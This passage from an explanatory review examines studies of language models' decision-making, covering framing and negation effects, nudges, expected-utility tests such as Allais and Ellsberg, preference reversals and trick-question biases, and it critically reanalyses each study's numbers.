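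Their figures for the two simplest forms show how often the models disagreed with each statement:

| Statement | American commercial models | Chinese commercial models | Small open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They should do it | 75% | 69% | 71% |
| They should not do it | 40% | 27% | 80% |

Elkins and Chun suggest that the small models respond to words such as "rob the store" and ignore the "not", which would explain why the two rates in the last column are so similar. A tendency to disagree with whatever the prompt proposes would explain the similarity just as well, and the experiment cannot show which explanation is correct.

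Some of the inconsistency may also be legitimate. A person can think an action is permissible but not required, and so reject both "they should" and "they should not". Such views are likely in dilemmas that Elkins and Chun selected for having no obvious answer. The researchers also note that "should not" can imply that someone has already considered the action. These possibilities could explain moderate differences, but hardly a difference of 100 points.

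Reasoning reduced the difference in some model families. For Grok 4.1, it fell from 48 points to 23, while other families improved less. As in the advice study, the dilemmas have no answer a model could calculate.

### Slanted descriptions

*Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents FRAGILE, a benchmark that changes the description of a situation rather than its numbers. It contains 24,070 decisions drawn from moral dilemmas, medical emergencies, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between personal obligations. After recording a model's initial choice, the researchers rewrote the prompt to favor the other option. They highlighted particular values, presented that option's consequences as short-term and the chosen option's as long-term, or described the other option more vividly. They also made plain paraphrases to see how often rewording alone would change the decision.

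Hwang and colleagues report that the slanted versions changed 28.6% of decisions on average. Their main tests used three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, whose averages were as follows:

| Change to the prompt | Decisions changed | Changed by a plain paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighting certain values | 41% | 20% |
| Short or long time horizon | 30% | 20% |
| More vivid description | 13% | 15% |

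Much of the headline figure is therefore ordinary instability, and on that measure vivid language had no more effect than a paraphrase. The slanted versions, however, caused larger shifts in how often a model chose each option over repeated answers, while many paraphrases changed only decisions that were already close.

Hwang and colleagues describe all the versions as factually the same, but this is doubtful for the first type. In one example, a post "with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate". A moderator who believed the second description would have less reason to remove the post. The time horizons may also add information, since a benefit this week differs from one in several months. The share of changed decisions is therefore an upper limit on how often these models broke invariance.

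### Nudges

A nudge steers people toward one option by changing how a choice is presented, without removing the other options. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025), Cherep, Maes and Singh tested eight models with a game that researchers had first used with people. The player sees several baskets and the value of each type of prize, but not how many prizes each basket holds. The player loses points for each of these numbers they reveal, then picks a basket and receives the value of its contents. A larger version of the study, with 14 models, appeared as *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (2026) in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

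Dolan (2026), in *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*, summarizes its results:

| Nudge | People who followed it | Models |
|---|---|---|
| One basket is the default | 88% | 99–100% for several models |
| An early suggestion to consider a random basket | 35% | Much higher for many models |
| A late suggestion | 25% | 7–13% for some models |
| Lower cost for revealing an unhelpful type of prize | 57% | 83–100% for most models |

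These nudges do more than redescribe the options. The default was always the basket with the most prizes, so accepting it was usually a good idea. In the 2025 experiment, having a default raised people's average score from 161 to 175 points. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku each averaged 179.5 points with a default, presumably because they always accepted it. In this case, the models scored higher than people because they were more sensitive to the nudge.

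The suggestions also revealed the largest number in the recommended basket. One read, "Consider basket 6 - it has 8 A prizes!" This is weak evidence, because every basket has a largest number and the researchers picked the early suggestions at random. A careful player would give the suggestion some weight but still compare the other baskets. Lowering the cost of a piece of information changes the game itself, so buying more of it can be rational, though not if the information is of little use.

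The experiments therefore test how well a model weighs a hint, which is a different skill from ignoring irrelevant wording. Following hints more often than people do is not necessarily a mistake, since people may follow them too seldom. But the models followed both good defaults and random suggestions, so a website's designer could steer an agent that shops there. According to Dolan, models that reasoned at length behaved more like people and were better at resisting unhelpful nudges, but the researchers estimate that running such agents could cost 30 to 100 times as much.

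## Do models' choices between gambles follow expected utility?

Tests of expected utility check whether a single utility function could explain all the choices made across different pairs of gambles. The pairs differ in substance, whereas framing experiments describe one pair of options in two ways. The best-known test is the Allais paradox, which the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953.

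### The Allais pattern

In *Decision-Making Paradoxes in Humans vs Machines*, Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz (2024) gave GPT-4 a version that Kahneman and Tversky had tried on people in 1979.

| | First gamble | Second gamble | People who chose the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 33% chance of $2,500 | 34% chance of $2,400 | 83% |
| Pair 2 | 33% chance of $2,500, 66% chance of $2,400, 1% chance of nothing | $2,400 for certain | 18% |

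Each majority choice looks reasonable. In pair 1 the odds are almost the same, so people go for the larger prize. In pair 2 they don't want to risk the 1% chance of nothing. But pair 2 is only pair 1 with a 66% chance of $2,400 added to both gambles. If u(0) = 0, preferring the first gamble in pair 1 means that

0.33u(2,500) > 0.34u(2,400).

Preferring the certain $2,400 in pair 2 means that u(2,400) > 0.33u(2,500) + 0.66u(2,400). Subtracting 0.66u(2,400) from both sides gives

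0.34u(2,400) > 0.33u(2,500).

No utility function satisfies both inequalities, so the two choices together violate independence.

Risk aversion is compatible with independence, so a study that finds a model to be cautious has found a preference the axiom allows. A cautious person whose utility is the square root of the money compares 0.33 × 50 = 16.50 with 0.34 × 48.99 = 16.66 and takes the second gamble in both pairs. Someone who cares only about the average payoff compares $825 with $816 and takes the first gamble in both. Both people satisfy independence, and only switching between the pairs violates it.

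GPT-4, at temperature 0, took the first gamble both times. It also passed a second version, in which people tend to prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000 but reverse that preference when both probabilities are divided by four. In all four answers, GPT-4 calculated the average payoffs and picked the higher one. Each answer opened with "To make a rational decision", so the experiment shows that GPT-4 could apply this rule, but it is weaker evidence of how the model chooses when a question doesn't look like a test of rationality. According to *A Simple Test of Expected Utility Theory with GPT*, an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, violated independence in the opposite direction from people.

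### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a problem that, unlike Allais's, omits some of the probabilities. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A winning bet pays $100.

| | Bet A wins on | Bet B wins on | Majority choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | Red (30 balls) | Yellow (0 to 60 balls) | A, 60% |
| Choice 2 | Red or black (30 to 90 balls) | Yellow or black (60 balls) | B, 72% |

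Choosing A in choice 1 suggests that red is more probable than yellow. Choosing B in choice 2 suggests that yellow is more probable than red, since black counts equally for both bets. As *From Insurance to Urns* explains, no combination of probabilities and utilities fits both choices. Together they violate the sure-thing principle of Leonard Savage, who extended expected utility to cases where the probabilities aren't given. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms take the probabilities as given, so the two choices don't contradict them directly.

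GPT-4 switched as people do. In choice 1 it compared the worst cases, 30 winning balls against possibly none. In choice 2 it wrongly stated that bet B had the higher chance of winning because its number of winning balls was fixed at 60, although bet A could win on as many as 90. A rule of comparing worst cases would produce both choices, and economists have built formal theories around such rules. GPT-4 chose consistently after Nobandegani and colleagues added general principles of rational choice to the prompt.

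A person's choice in one urn problem is also a poor guide to how they choose in general. The paper *Ever since Ellsberg* found that people's choices were as consistent with expected utility when the odds were unknown as when they were known.

Later evidence on models is less direct. *Sparks of Rationality* offered models a choice between an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and an urn with 50 balls in an unspecified mix. Most models nearly always chose the known urn, a stronger tendency than people typically show. But both bets, as the paper describes them, paid only on red. An agent that maximizes expected utility and thinks half the balls in the unknown urn are red is indifferent between the two bets, so it may pick the known urn every time. Demonstrating Ellsberg's pattern would also require offering a bet on black and showing that the model would give up some money to keep the known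 odds.

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) tested GPT-4o and a Claude model on urn gambles. GPT-4o's choices followed expected utility less closely at higher temperatures, and the results for Claude were inconclusive. The study could not detect ambiguity aversion, the dislike of unknown odds, because its statistical model had no term for it.

### A battery for the four axioms

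In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues also tested all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. For completeness, they asked each question with the options in both orders and counted a violation if the model declined to compare the options or changed its answer when the order changed. For continuity, they offered $20 for certain against a gamble that paid $30 with probability p and $10 otherwise. They raised p from 0 to 100% in steps of five percentage points and expected the model to switch to the gamble once and stay with it.

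In every family tested, models' choices followed expected utility more often with reasoning than without it. Andrews describes the violations as widespread and the improvement from reasoning as substantial. Tak and colleagues conclude that studies of economic behavior should not rely on models without reasoning, because those models' choices may not reflect any stable preference.

The tests are easier than Allais's problem, however. In the published example for independence, the model chooses between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. The $30 gamble can never turn out worse, so a model only has to prefer $30 to $20 to pass. An agent that refuses the gamble at every p below 100% would also pass the continuity test, even though the continuity axiom forbids exactly that behavior. The battery is good at detecting erratic answers, but a high score does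 not mean that a model would avoid the Allais pattern.

A model's written reasoning does not always explain its choice either. When the researchers asked Qwen3-8B whether it preferred $20 or $30, it reasoned that it should answer "Indifferent" because an AI cannot receive money, but then it chose the $30.

### Weighing probabilities and losses

When the researchers examined Qwen3-4B more closely with reasoning on, its choices switched sharply where the gamble and the certain amount were worth the same on average. Such a model would take a 40% chance of $55 over a certain $20, because the gamble is worth $22 on average, but would refuse a 40% chance of $45, which is worth $18. Models without reasoning often barely responded to the difference in average payoff.

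To find out whether Qwen3 distorted the stated odds, Tak and colleagues fitted a standard formula for the weight that a chooser gives to a probability p:

w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)<sup>α</sup>).

If α and β are both 1, then w(p) = p and there is no distortion. If α is 0.65 and β is 1, a 5% chance counts as 13% and a 90% chance as 79%, much like the distortion usually found in people. This produces the Allais pattern even in someone who values every dollar equally. An 80% chance of $4,000 is then worth 0.686 × 4,000 = 2,743, less than a certain $3,000. If both chances are divided by four, to 20% and 25%, the $4,000 gamble is worth 0.256 × 4,000 = 1,024, more than the $3,000 gamble at 0.290 × 3,000 = 871.

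Qwen3's fitted curve was close to a straight line, the result most relevant to independence. The utility it gave to money was also nearly proportional to the amount, and it showed little sign of loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. It accepted an even chance of winning one sum or losing another roughly when the gain exceeded the loss. An agent could still satisfy the axioms and maximize expected utility if it valued each extra dollar less than the last, or minded losing $10 twice as much as it enjoyed winning $10. Loss aversion causes inconsistency when the wording determines what counts as a loss, as in the disease problem.

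Other models have different profiles. In a game with colored boxes, *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) estimated that all the tested models distorted probabilities more than people did. GPT and Gemini models were more risk-averse than people, while Claude and DeepSeek were strongly risk-seeking.

Qwen3's choices also changed when the researchers told it to pretend to feel an emotion or added a pattern associated with that emotion to its internal activations. Both methods modestly lowered its compliance with the axioms, and stronger versions lowered it further. Qwen3 almost never gambled when prompted to be afraid, but when prompted to be angry it gambled more, even on bets worth less than the certain amount.

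Refusing every gamble is extreme risk aversion, which the axioms permit. The lower compliance is harder to interpret because the prompts for continuity and independence told the model to maximize its money, which conflicts with the instruction to play a frightened person. Changing the model's activations instead avoids this conflict but can disrupt the model's reasoning. In one example with injected fear, Qwen3-8B's response lost track of the question.

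### Prices that contradict choices

An agent should value a gamble or an object the same whether it is choosing, buying or selling it. People typically ask more for a mug they own than they would pay for it, which economists call the endowment effect. Tak and colleagues found the reverse in every model they tested. For small objects such as mugs and notebooks, Qwen3-4B would accept an average of $5.17 to sell but pay up to $7.89 to buy.

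The gap between people's selling and buying prices mainly prevents trades, but Qwen3's reversed gap could cost it money. If it traded at its stated prices, someone could sell it an object for $7.89, buy the object back for $5.17 and repeat, making $2.72 each time. The researchers suspected that a request to sell the object implied that its owner wanted to get rid of it, so they told the model that the object was an unexpected gift and that someone else wanted to buy it. The average selling price was still only $4.13. The researchers suggest that training models to be helpful makes them name a fair price rather than hold out for a good one.

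A related contradiction appears in much stronger models. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an experiment with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 28 pairs of gambles, each pairing a likely small prize with an unlikely large one. In separate sessions, the models chose between the two gambles and gave a selling price for each. An expected-utility maximizer must put the higher price on the gamble it prefers.

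Because the answers varied, the experiment calculated how often a randomly drawn choice and a randomly drawn pair of prices would disagree. Suppose a model chooses the safer gamble 80% of the time but prices it higher only 35% of the time. The two disagree in 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 59% of random pairings. Even the most favorable matching of choices with prices would leave 80 − 35 = 45% in disagreement, so noise alone cannot explain the mismatch. These are the averages for the four models:

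| | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Choice and prices disagree | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Chooses the safer gamble, prices the riskier one higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chooses the riskier gamble, prices the safer one higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Disagreement under the most favorable matching | 34.2% | 27.1% |

More reasoning reduced the total by about 18 points but the unavoidable part by only seven, which means much of the improvement came from a reduction in noise. The mismatch between choices and prices was mostly in the direction psychologists first reported in people in 1971. One explanation is that a choice draws attention to the odds, while a request for a price draws attention to the size of the prize. The models' answers were rarely inconsistent when one gamble was clearly better. Some of the 28 pairs had almost equal average payoffs, so inconsistent answers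 about those pairs would cost a user little.

### Reading utilities from token scores

Buchanan and Foster, in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured preferences from token scores instead of prices. If labels A and B have scores z<sub>A</sub> and z<sub>B</sub>, and the model considers only those two labels, the chance that it answers A at temperature T is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z<sub>A</sub> − z<sub>B</sub>)/T)).

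Economists use the same formula in random-utility models, where a chooser gives each option a fixed utility, adds a random shock to each and takes the option with the highest total. If the shocks follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, with a spread proportional to T, the chance of choosing A is exactly P(A). We can therefore read the scores as utilities and the temperature as the amount of noise. At temperature 1, a model chooses A 73% of the time if A scores one point higher than the alternative.

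This equivalence is purely mathematical and would hold even if the scores were meaningless. The scores behave like preferences only if the gaps between them stay stable across prompts, which the six diagnostics check. The options were portfolios described by an expected return and a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the return varies.

| Diagnostic | What it requires | Scores of the twelve models |
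|---|---|---|
| Completeness | All the probability goes to the labels on offer | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios get the same probability | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | The model prefers a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | Choices among three portfolios do not form a cycle | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Continuity | As a worse portfolio gradually becomes a better one, the preference passes through indifference | 1.000 for all |
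| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a third portfolio that is worse than both leaves the odds between the first two unchanged | 0.122 to 0.920 |

The paper's text gives a transitivity range of 0.957 to 1.000, which is correct for eleven models, but its table lists 0.857 for Claude Haiku 4.5. None of the six diagnostics tests von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, because the models never chose between mixtures of gambles.

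Buchanan and Foster read the scores of the seven open-weight models directly. They did not have access to the scores of the GPT and Claude models, so they asked each question 20 to 50 times at temperature 1 and estimated the probabilities from the answers. Some of Claude Haiku's cycles may therefore be sampling noise. First-token probabilities were available for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, so one query per question was enough for the diagnostics.

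The low reflexivity scores mean that most models strongly favored one label or position when the two portfolios were identical. Buchanan and Foster call this harmless because the user gets the same portfolio either way. They also say it happens only with identical options, but their appendix contradicts this. When they swapped the positions of two different portfolios, the open-weight models chose the same position both times in 14% of comparisons that traded return against risk, and in 42% when the two portfolios had about the same estimated utility. This never happened when one portfolio was better on both return and risk. The transitivity scores come from averages over both orders, so they don't measure how consistent a model is when a user presents each pair only once.

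Adding a clearly worse third portfolio also had little effect on the ranking but a large effect on the odds. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 means the odds changed by a factor of about 15. Dividing the odds by 15 would reduce a 99.5% chance of choosing A over B to 93%, but a 60% chance to only 9%.

The score is a poor way to compare models, though, because it depends on the size of their score gaps. An extra point of return moved Gemma 4's scores almost 40 times as much as those of Llama 3.1 8B, which had the best result. When the researchers trained three versions of Llama toward the same preferences but with score gaps in the ratio 1 to 2 to 4, the results were 0.948, 0.857 and 0.496, respectively.

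### How cautious is a model?

Buchanan and Foster summarized each model's attitude to risk in one number, β, by fitting the utility function

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percent. A positive β means risk aversion. Consider a portfolio with a return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, and another with 12% and 30%. At β = 0.003, the estimate for Qwen3 8B, their utilities are 6.6 and 8.9, so the riskier one wins. At β = 0.011, the estimate for Ministral 3, they are 2.9 and 0.5, so the safer one wins. Both models can satisfy every axiom while giving a client opposite advice.

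The researchers also repeated the test on the open-weight models with two other prompts, and some estimates changed a great deal:

| Model | Original prompt | Compact table | Reworded sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Qwen3 (14B) | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |

With the compact table, Llama was almost indifferent to risk. A consistent agent can have any β, but its β should not depend on the prompt's layout. A formula that fits a model's choices in one task also may not fit its choices in another. The formula described Gemma 2 9B's portfolio choices well, but *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) found that neither expected utility nor prospect theory captured the same model's preferences among gambles with three outcomes.

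The models gave all these answers without writing out their reasoning. In a side test, four small models explained their reasoning before choosing. The effect of position grew in three of them, and in Qwen3 8B it grew and changed direction. Ge and colleagues found that order hardly affected reasoning models, but their gambles had a payoff to calculate. Choosing between return and risk requires a preference that the prompt does not supply, and asking a small model to explain its reasoning does not give it a stable preference.

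Buchanan and Foster showed that training can give a model a precise attitude to risk. They trained Llama 3.1 8B so that its score gaps matched the utility function at a chosen β, then tested it on new portfolios. With a target of 0.0001 the estimate was 0.000087, and with a target of 0.0045 it was 0.00456. They report that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but by their standard errors both fall just outside. The differences are too small to matter in practice. After training, the model gave identical portfolios almost equal probabilities, partly because the training directly penalized favoring a label. However, the more risk-averse version was slightly less consistent than the original in other respects, doing worse on transitivity and on ignoring a worse third option.

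## Do models err as people do, and do the errors fade as models improve?

Some of the best-known evidence that language models are irrational comes from trick questions, which test neither probabilities nor preferences. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) gave such questions to ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to GPT-4, in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*. The preprint is titled *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*.

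In one question, a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days. How long does it take to fill half the cave? Many people halve 60 and answer 30. The right answer is 59, because the cave goes from half full to full on the last day. A model that answers 30 has made a reasoning error, but it has not broken an axiom of preference, because the question involves no choice between options.

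Hagendorff and colleagues tested language models on 150 math problems of three types. Some were about doubling, some gave the total price of two objects and the difference between their prices, and some asked, for example, how long 4 people need to tailor 4 jackets if 7 people tailor 7 jackets in 7 hours. Another 50 questions, called semantic illusions, contained a false assumption. One asked which artist designed the Sagrada Família in Madrid, although the church is in Barcelona. The researchers wrote new items because the models had probably seen the classic ones in training. They set the models' temperature to 0 and gave 455 people four questions each.

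The researchers counted an answer as intuitive if it was the mistake the question invites. For the semantic illusions, they counted a mistake only if the model knew the relevant fact when asked about it separately.

| | Math problems, correct | Math problems, intuitive error | Semantic illusions, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 26% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% | 18% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 74% |
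| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 88% |

Intuitive errors became more common before they disappeared. They made up less than 5% of answers to the math problems from the earliest models, 21% from a mid-sized version of GPT-3, and 70% to 90% from its largest versions. The earliest models mostly gave nonsensical answers, such as GPT-1's "a lot". A model has to understand a trick question before it can fall for it, so the rise in human-like errors was partly a sign of progress.

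### With and without written steps

The ChatGPT models wrote out their reasoning without being told to in 97% of answers for GPT-3.5 and 85% for GPT-4. To see whether this explained their success, Hagendorff and colleagues added "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" to GPT-3's prompts. Its correct answers rose from 5% to 28%, and its intuitive errors fell from 80% to 29%. But other errors rose from 15% to 43%, because GPT-3 often set up the problem wrongly or made mistakes solving it.

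They also told the ChatGPT models to give the shortest possible answer without explaining it. GPT-3.5's accuracy did not change significantly, but GPT-4's fell from 95% to 88%, and its intuitive errors rose from zero to 10%. Written reasoning therefore helped, but the ChatGPT models could solve most of the problems without it.

Hagendorff and colleagues compare this to a person's trained intuition. They showed that GPT-3 could acquire something similar from solved examples in the prompt. Two examples raised its accuracy on jacket problems from 2% to 92%, and seven raised its accuracy on doubling problems from 12% to 92%. But each type has a shortcut. Subtracting one from the total time solves the doubling problems, and repeating the time in the question solves the jacket problems. They acknowledge that some models may have seen enough similar problems in training to solve these from memory.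 Rewording the problems does not rule this out if the same shortcut still works.

The semantic illusions vary more, so memory is less likely to explain those results. But all 50 contain a false assumption, so a model that objected to every question would have got a perfect score.

In a separate preprint, *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) looked at what triggered the errors. GPT-3 answered every price problem correctly once they removed "more than", and 98% of the growth problems once they removed "doubles" or "triples". These edits also made the problems easier, but the results show that GPT-3 could do the arithmetic and that particular phrases led it to the wrong calculation.

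### GPT-3 as a participant in psychology experiments

In earlier work, Binz and Schulz (2023), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, tested a single model on famous problems, treating it as a participant in classic experiments. On 12 short problems, GPT-3 gave six correct answers and six wrong answers that people also commonly give. It gave the intuitive wrong answer to all three of the original cognitive reflection problems. It also judged that Linda, a politically active woman, was more likely to be both a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which breaks the rule that "A and B" cannot be more probable than A.

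Binz and Schulz counted all 12 of GPT-3's answers as human-like, but they did not conclude that it reasoned like a person. Small changes to the problems led to very different answers. In one problem, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the task is to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right choice is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule. GPT-3 chose correctly, although most people choose A and 4. When Binz and Schulz listed the same cards as 4, 7, A and K, it chose A and K. In another problem, 15% of a city's cabs were blue and 85% were green. GPT-3 put the chance that a cab in an accident was black at 20%, although none of the city's cabs were black.

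They therefore also gave GPT-3 more than 13,000 choices between gambles from a recent dataset. The largest version chose better than chance but worse than people. It showed three of the six biases that Kahneman and Tversky found in people, including a preference for certain outcomes over risky ones with a slightly higher average payoff.

### Errors that people don't make

In *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024) gave seven models 12 classic problems, ten times each, at the default settings, and judged the reasoning as well as the final answer.

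| Model | Right, sound reasoning | Right, faulty reasoning | Wrong as people often are | Wrong in another way | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69.2% | 11.7% | 4.2% | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude 2 | 55.0% | 10.0% | 12.5% | 21.7% | 0.8% |
| Bard | 35.8% | 23.3% | 8.3% | 32.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 29.2% | 4.2% | 21.7% | 44.2% | 0.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 15.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 38.3% | 41.7% |
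| Llama 2 13B | 5.0% | 19.2% | 3.3% | 70.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.5% | 19.2% | 16.7% | 60.8% | 0.8% |

Only about a fifth of all wrong answers were the typical human mistake. The rest came from bad arithmetic, false statements or faulty logic, and some contradicted the model's own correct reasoning. This is compatible with Hagendorff and colleagues' result for GPT-3, because each of their questions invited one specific mistake, whereas many of these problems required calculations that a weak model could get wrong in many ways.

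The answers also varied between repeats. GPT-4 solved a problem about interpreting an AIDS test in five runs out of ten, and Claude 2 solved the card problem in six. Each problem has one right answer, so a model that changes its answer must sometimes be wrong. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi call this inconsistency a further kind of irrationality. It could equally be a lack of skill, like a student who solves a type of problem only half the time.

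### Have the models seen the questions before?

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's results also suggest that the models had memorized some answers. All seven models did well on the original version of the Monty Hall problem, a famous puzzle about whether to switch doors in a game show, and all but Claude 2 named it in at least some runs. Llama 2 13B answered it correctly in all ten runs but gave sound reasoning in only four. Bard identified the Linda problem in every run and always answered it correctly, while Claude 2 never named it and was right twice. People do better when such problems are worded more clearly, but most of the models did not, perhaps because the original wording was more familiar.

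Researchers have tried to get around this by writing new versions. *Meaningless is better* (2024) describes a rewritten Linda problem about a woman reading in a café. GPT-3.5 did not apply the rule that "A and B" cannot be more probable than A alone, and it seems to have based its answer on the woman not having confirmed an interest in reading.

A harder test keeps a problem's familiar wording but changes a crucial detail. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 158 simple problems in Chinese and altered each one so that the usual method no longer worked. In one problem, the task is to find when two cars that start 300 kilometers apart and drive toward each other will meet. In the altered version, they drive away from each other, so they never meet.

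| Model | Original problems | Altered problems |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86% | 23% |
| OpenAI o1 | 86% | 30% |
| GPT-4.5 | 81% | 27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with long reasoning | 80% | 25% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without | 77% | 27% |

Long reasoning improved scores on the original problems but made little difference on the altered ones. The drop is partly due to the study's design, because Yan and colleagues chose originals that leading models could solve, and a fifth of the altered problems have no solution. A model might also mistake the altered detail for a typo and answer the question the user probably meant. But when the prompt guaranteed that the problem was correct and told the models to take it literally, o1's score rose only to 41% and DeepSeek-R1's to 26%.

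These models date from early 2025. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested newer ones, with their thinking modes off, on riddles and on similar questions that contained no trick. GPT-5.4 correctly answered 91% of the riddles and 44% of the questions without a trick. The next table shows how often each model reasoned as if there were a trick.

| Model | Real riddles | Imitations without a trick |
|---|---|---|
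| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98% | 78% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 3% |

GPT-3 missed the tricks in Hagendorff and colleagues' questions, while most of these newer models answered questions without tricks as if they had them. Both are failures to answer the question as written. Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided the second error almost completely, so it is not inevitable in current models. But three strong models made it, which shows that a model can score highly on classic trick questions by answering as if there were a trick.

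*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) also found that newer models tend to err in the opposite direction from people. It measured bias on 30 items, scoring errors in the typical human direction as positive. Every model's average was negative, between −0.23 and −0.10, whatever its reasoning budget. The main exception was anchoring, in which an estimate shifts toward an irrelevant number.

The study also compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from the same four families. The size of the bias was 0.031 higher for the reasoning models (95% confidence interval −0.010 to 0.074). The difference could be due to chance, but any reduction in bias from reasoning on these items is probably small.

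Some human-like errors remain. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English, Hebrew and Russian. The models beat people on the card problem in every condition except ChatGPT in Russian. But on questions about word frequency, they still showed signs of the availability heuristic, the habit of judging something common because examples come to mind easily. A model can work out or remember the logical solution to the card problem, but without a word list it has to estimate word frequencies.

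### More rational beliefs, more human preferences?

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, argue that the trend depends on the kind of question. They compared a large model from each of four companies with a smaller one and an older one from the same company. They asked each of the 12 models ten questions about beliefs and six about preferences, 100 times each. The table shows results for the four large models.

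| Model | Belief questions with mostly rational answers, out of 10 | Preference questions with mostly human-like errors, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10 | 5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 8 | 4 |
| GPT-4 | 8 | 3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5 | 3 |

Larger and newer models were more rational in their beliefs but less rational in their preferences. On the belief questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro two. On the preference questions, Claude 2 made human-like errors on one, Claude 3 Haiku on three, and the larger Claude 3 Opus on four.

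One preference question shows how Bini and colleagues scored the answers. The model first receives $1,000 and chooses between gaining another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of gaining another $1,000. It then receives $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both times, it is choosing between ending with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending with $1,000 or $2,000. People tend to take the certain option first and the gamble second, which is inconsistent if only the final amount matters.

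Bini and colleagues count the answers as rational only if the model takes the certain option both times. They classify a model that gambles both times as "other", although its choices are also consistent and a risk-seeking utility function would explain them. Their score on this question therefore measures caution as well as consistency. The increase in human-like answers to preference questions was statistically significant only between older and newer models, not between smaller and larger ones.

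The finding about beliefs has limits too. In another task, models forecast the next values of a random series from its graph. In such a series, each value is expected to be a fixed fraction of the one before. If the fraction is 0.2 and the current value is 50, the best forecast is 10 for the next step and almost zero for five steps ahead. People tend to expect the current value to persist too long. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro were nearly right about the next step but made the human error five steps ahead. Telling them what kind of process produced the series made their next-step forecasts worse.

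Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback made the models' preferences more like people's, but they did not test this. None of their 12 models was a reasoning model. In later experiments with gambles, reasoning models mostly chose the option with the higher average payoff, so the trend toward human-like preferences did not continue in tasks where a model can calculate an answer.

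### The gap between a model's best and average answers

*In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, by Qian and He, proposes a different measure of irrationality. Qian and He ask a model the same question many times, usually 64, and subtract the average quality of its answers from the quality of the best one. They call the difference rational value risk. On a math problem, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If a model gets 48 of 64 answers right, its risk on that problem is 1 − 48/64 = 0.25. If it gets none right, its best and average scores are both 0, so its risk is also 0.

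Four of the models had the following results on MathArena, a set of difficult competition problems. The last column is 100% minus the sum of the other two.

| Model | Problems with no correct answer in any try | Rational value risk | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.3% | 11.4% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.0% | 36.0% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 18.3% | 24.8% | 56.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.0% | 26.4% | 58.6% |

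Llama has the lowest risk because it can solve hardly any of the problems, so the measure cannot rank models by how rational they are. It shows how much a model would gain if it could always select its best answer. Calling this gap irrational is questionable, since a model that finds the right answer once in 64 tries may have no way to identify it. The measure also depends on temperature. At temperature zero, a model gives practically the same answer every time, so its risk is close to zero even if that answer is wrong.

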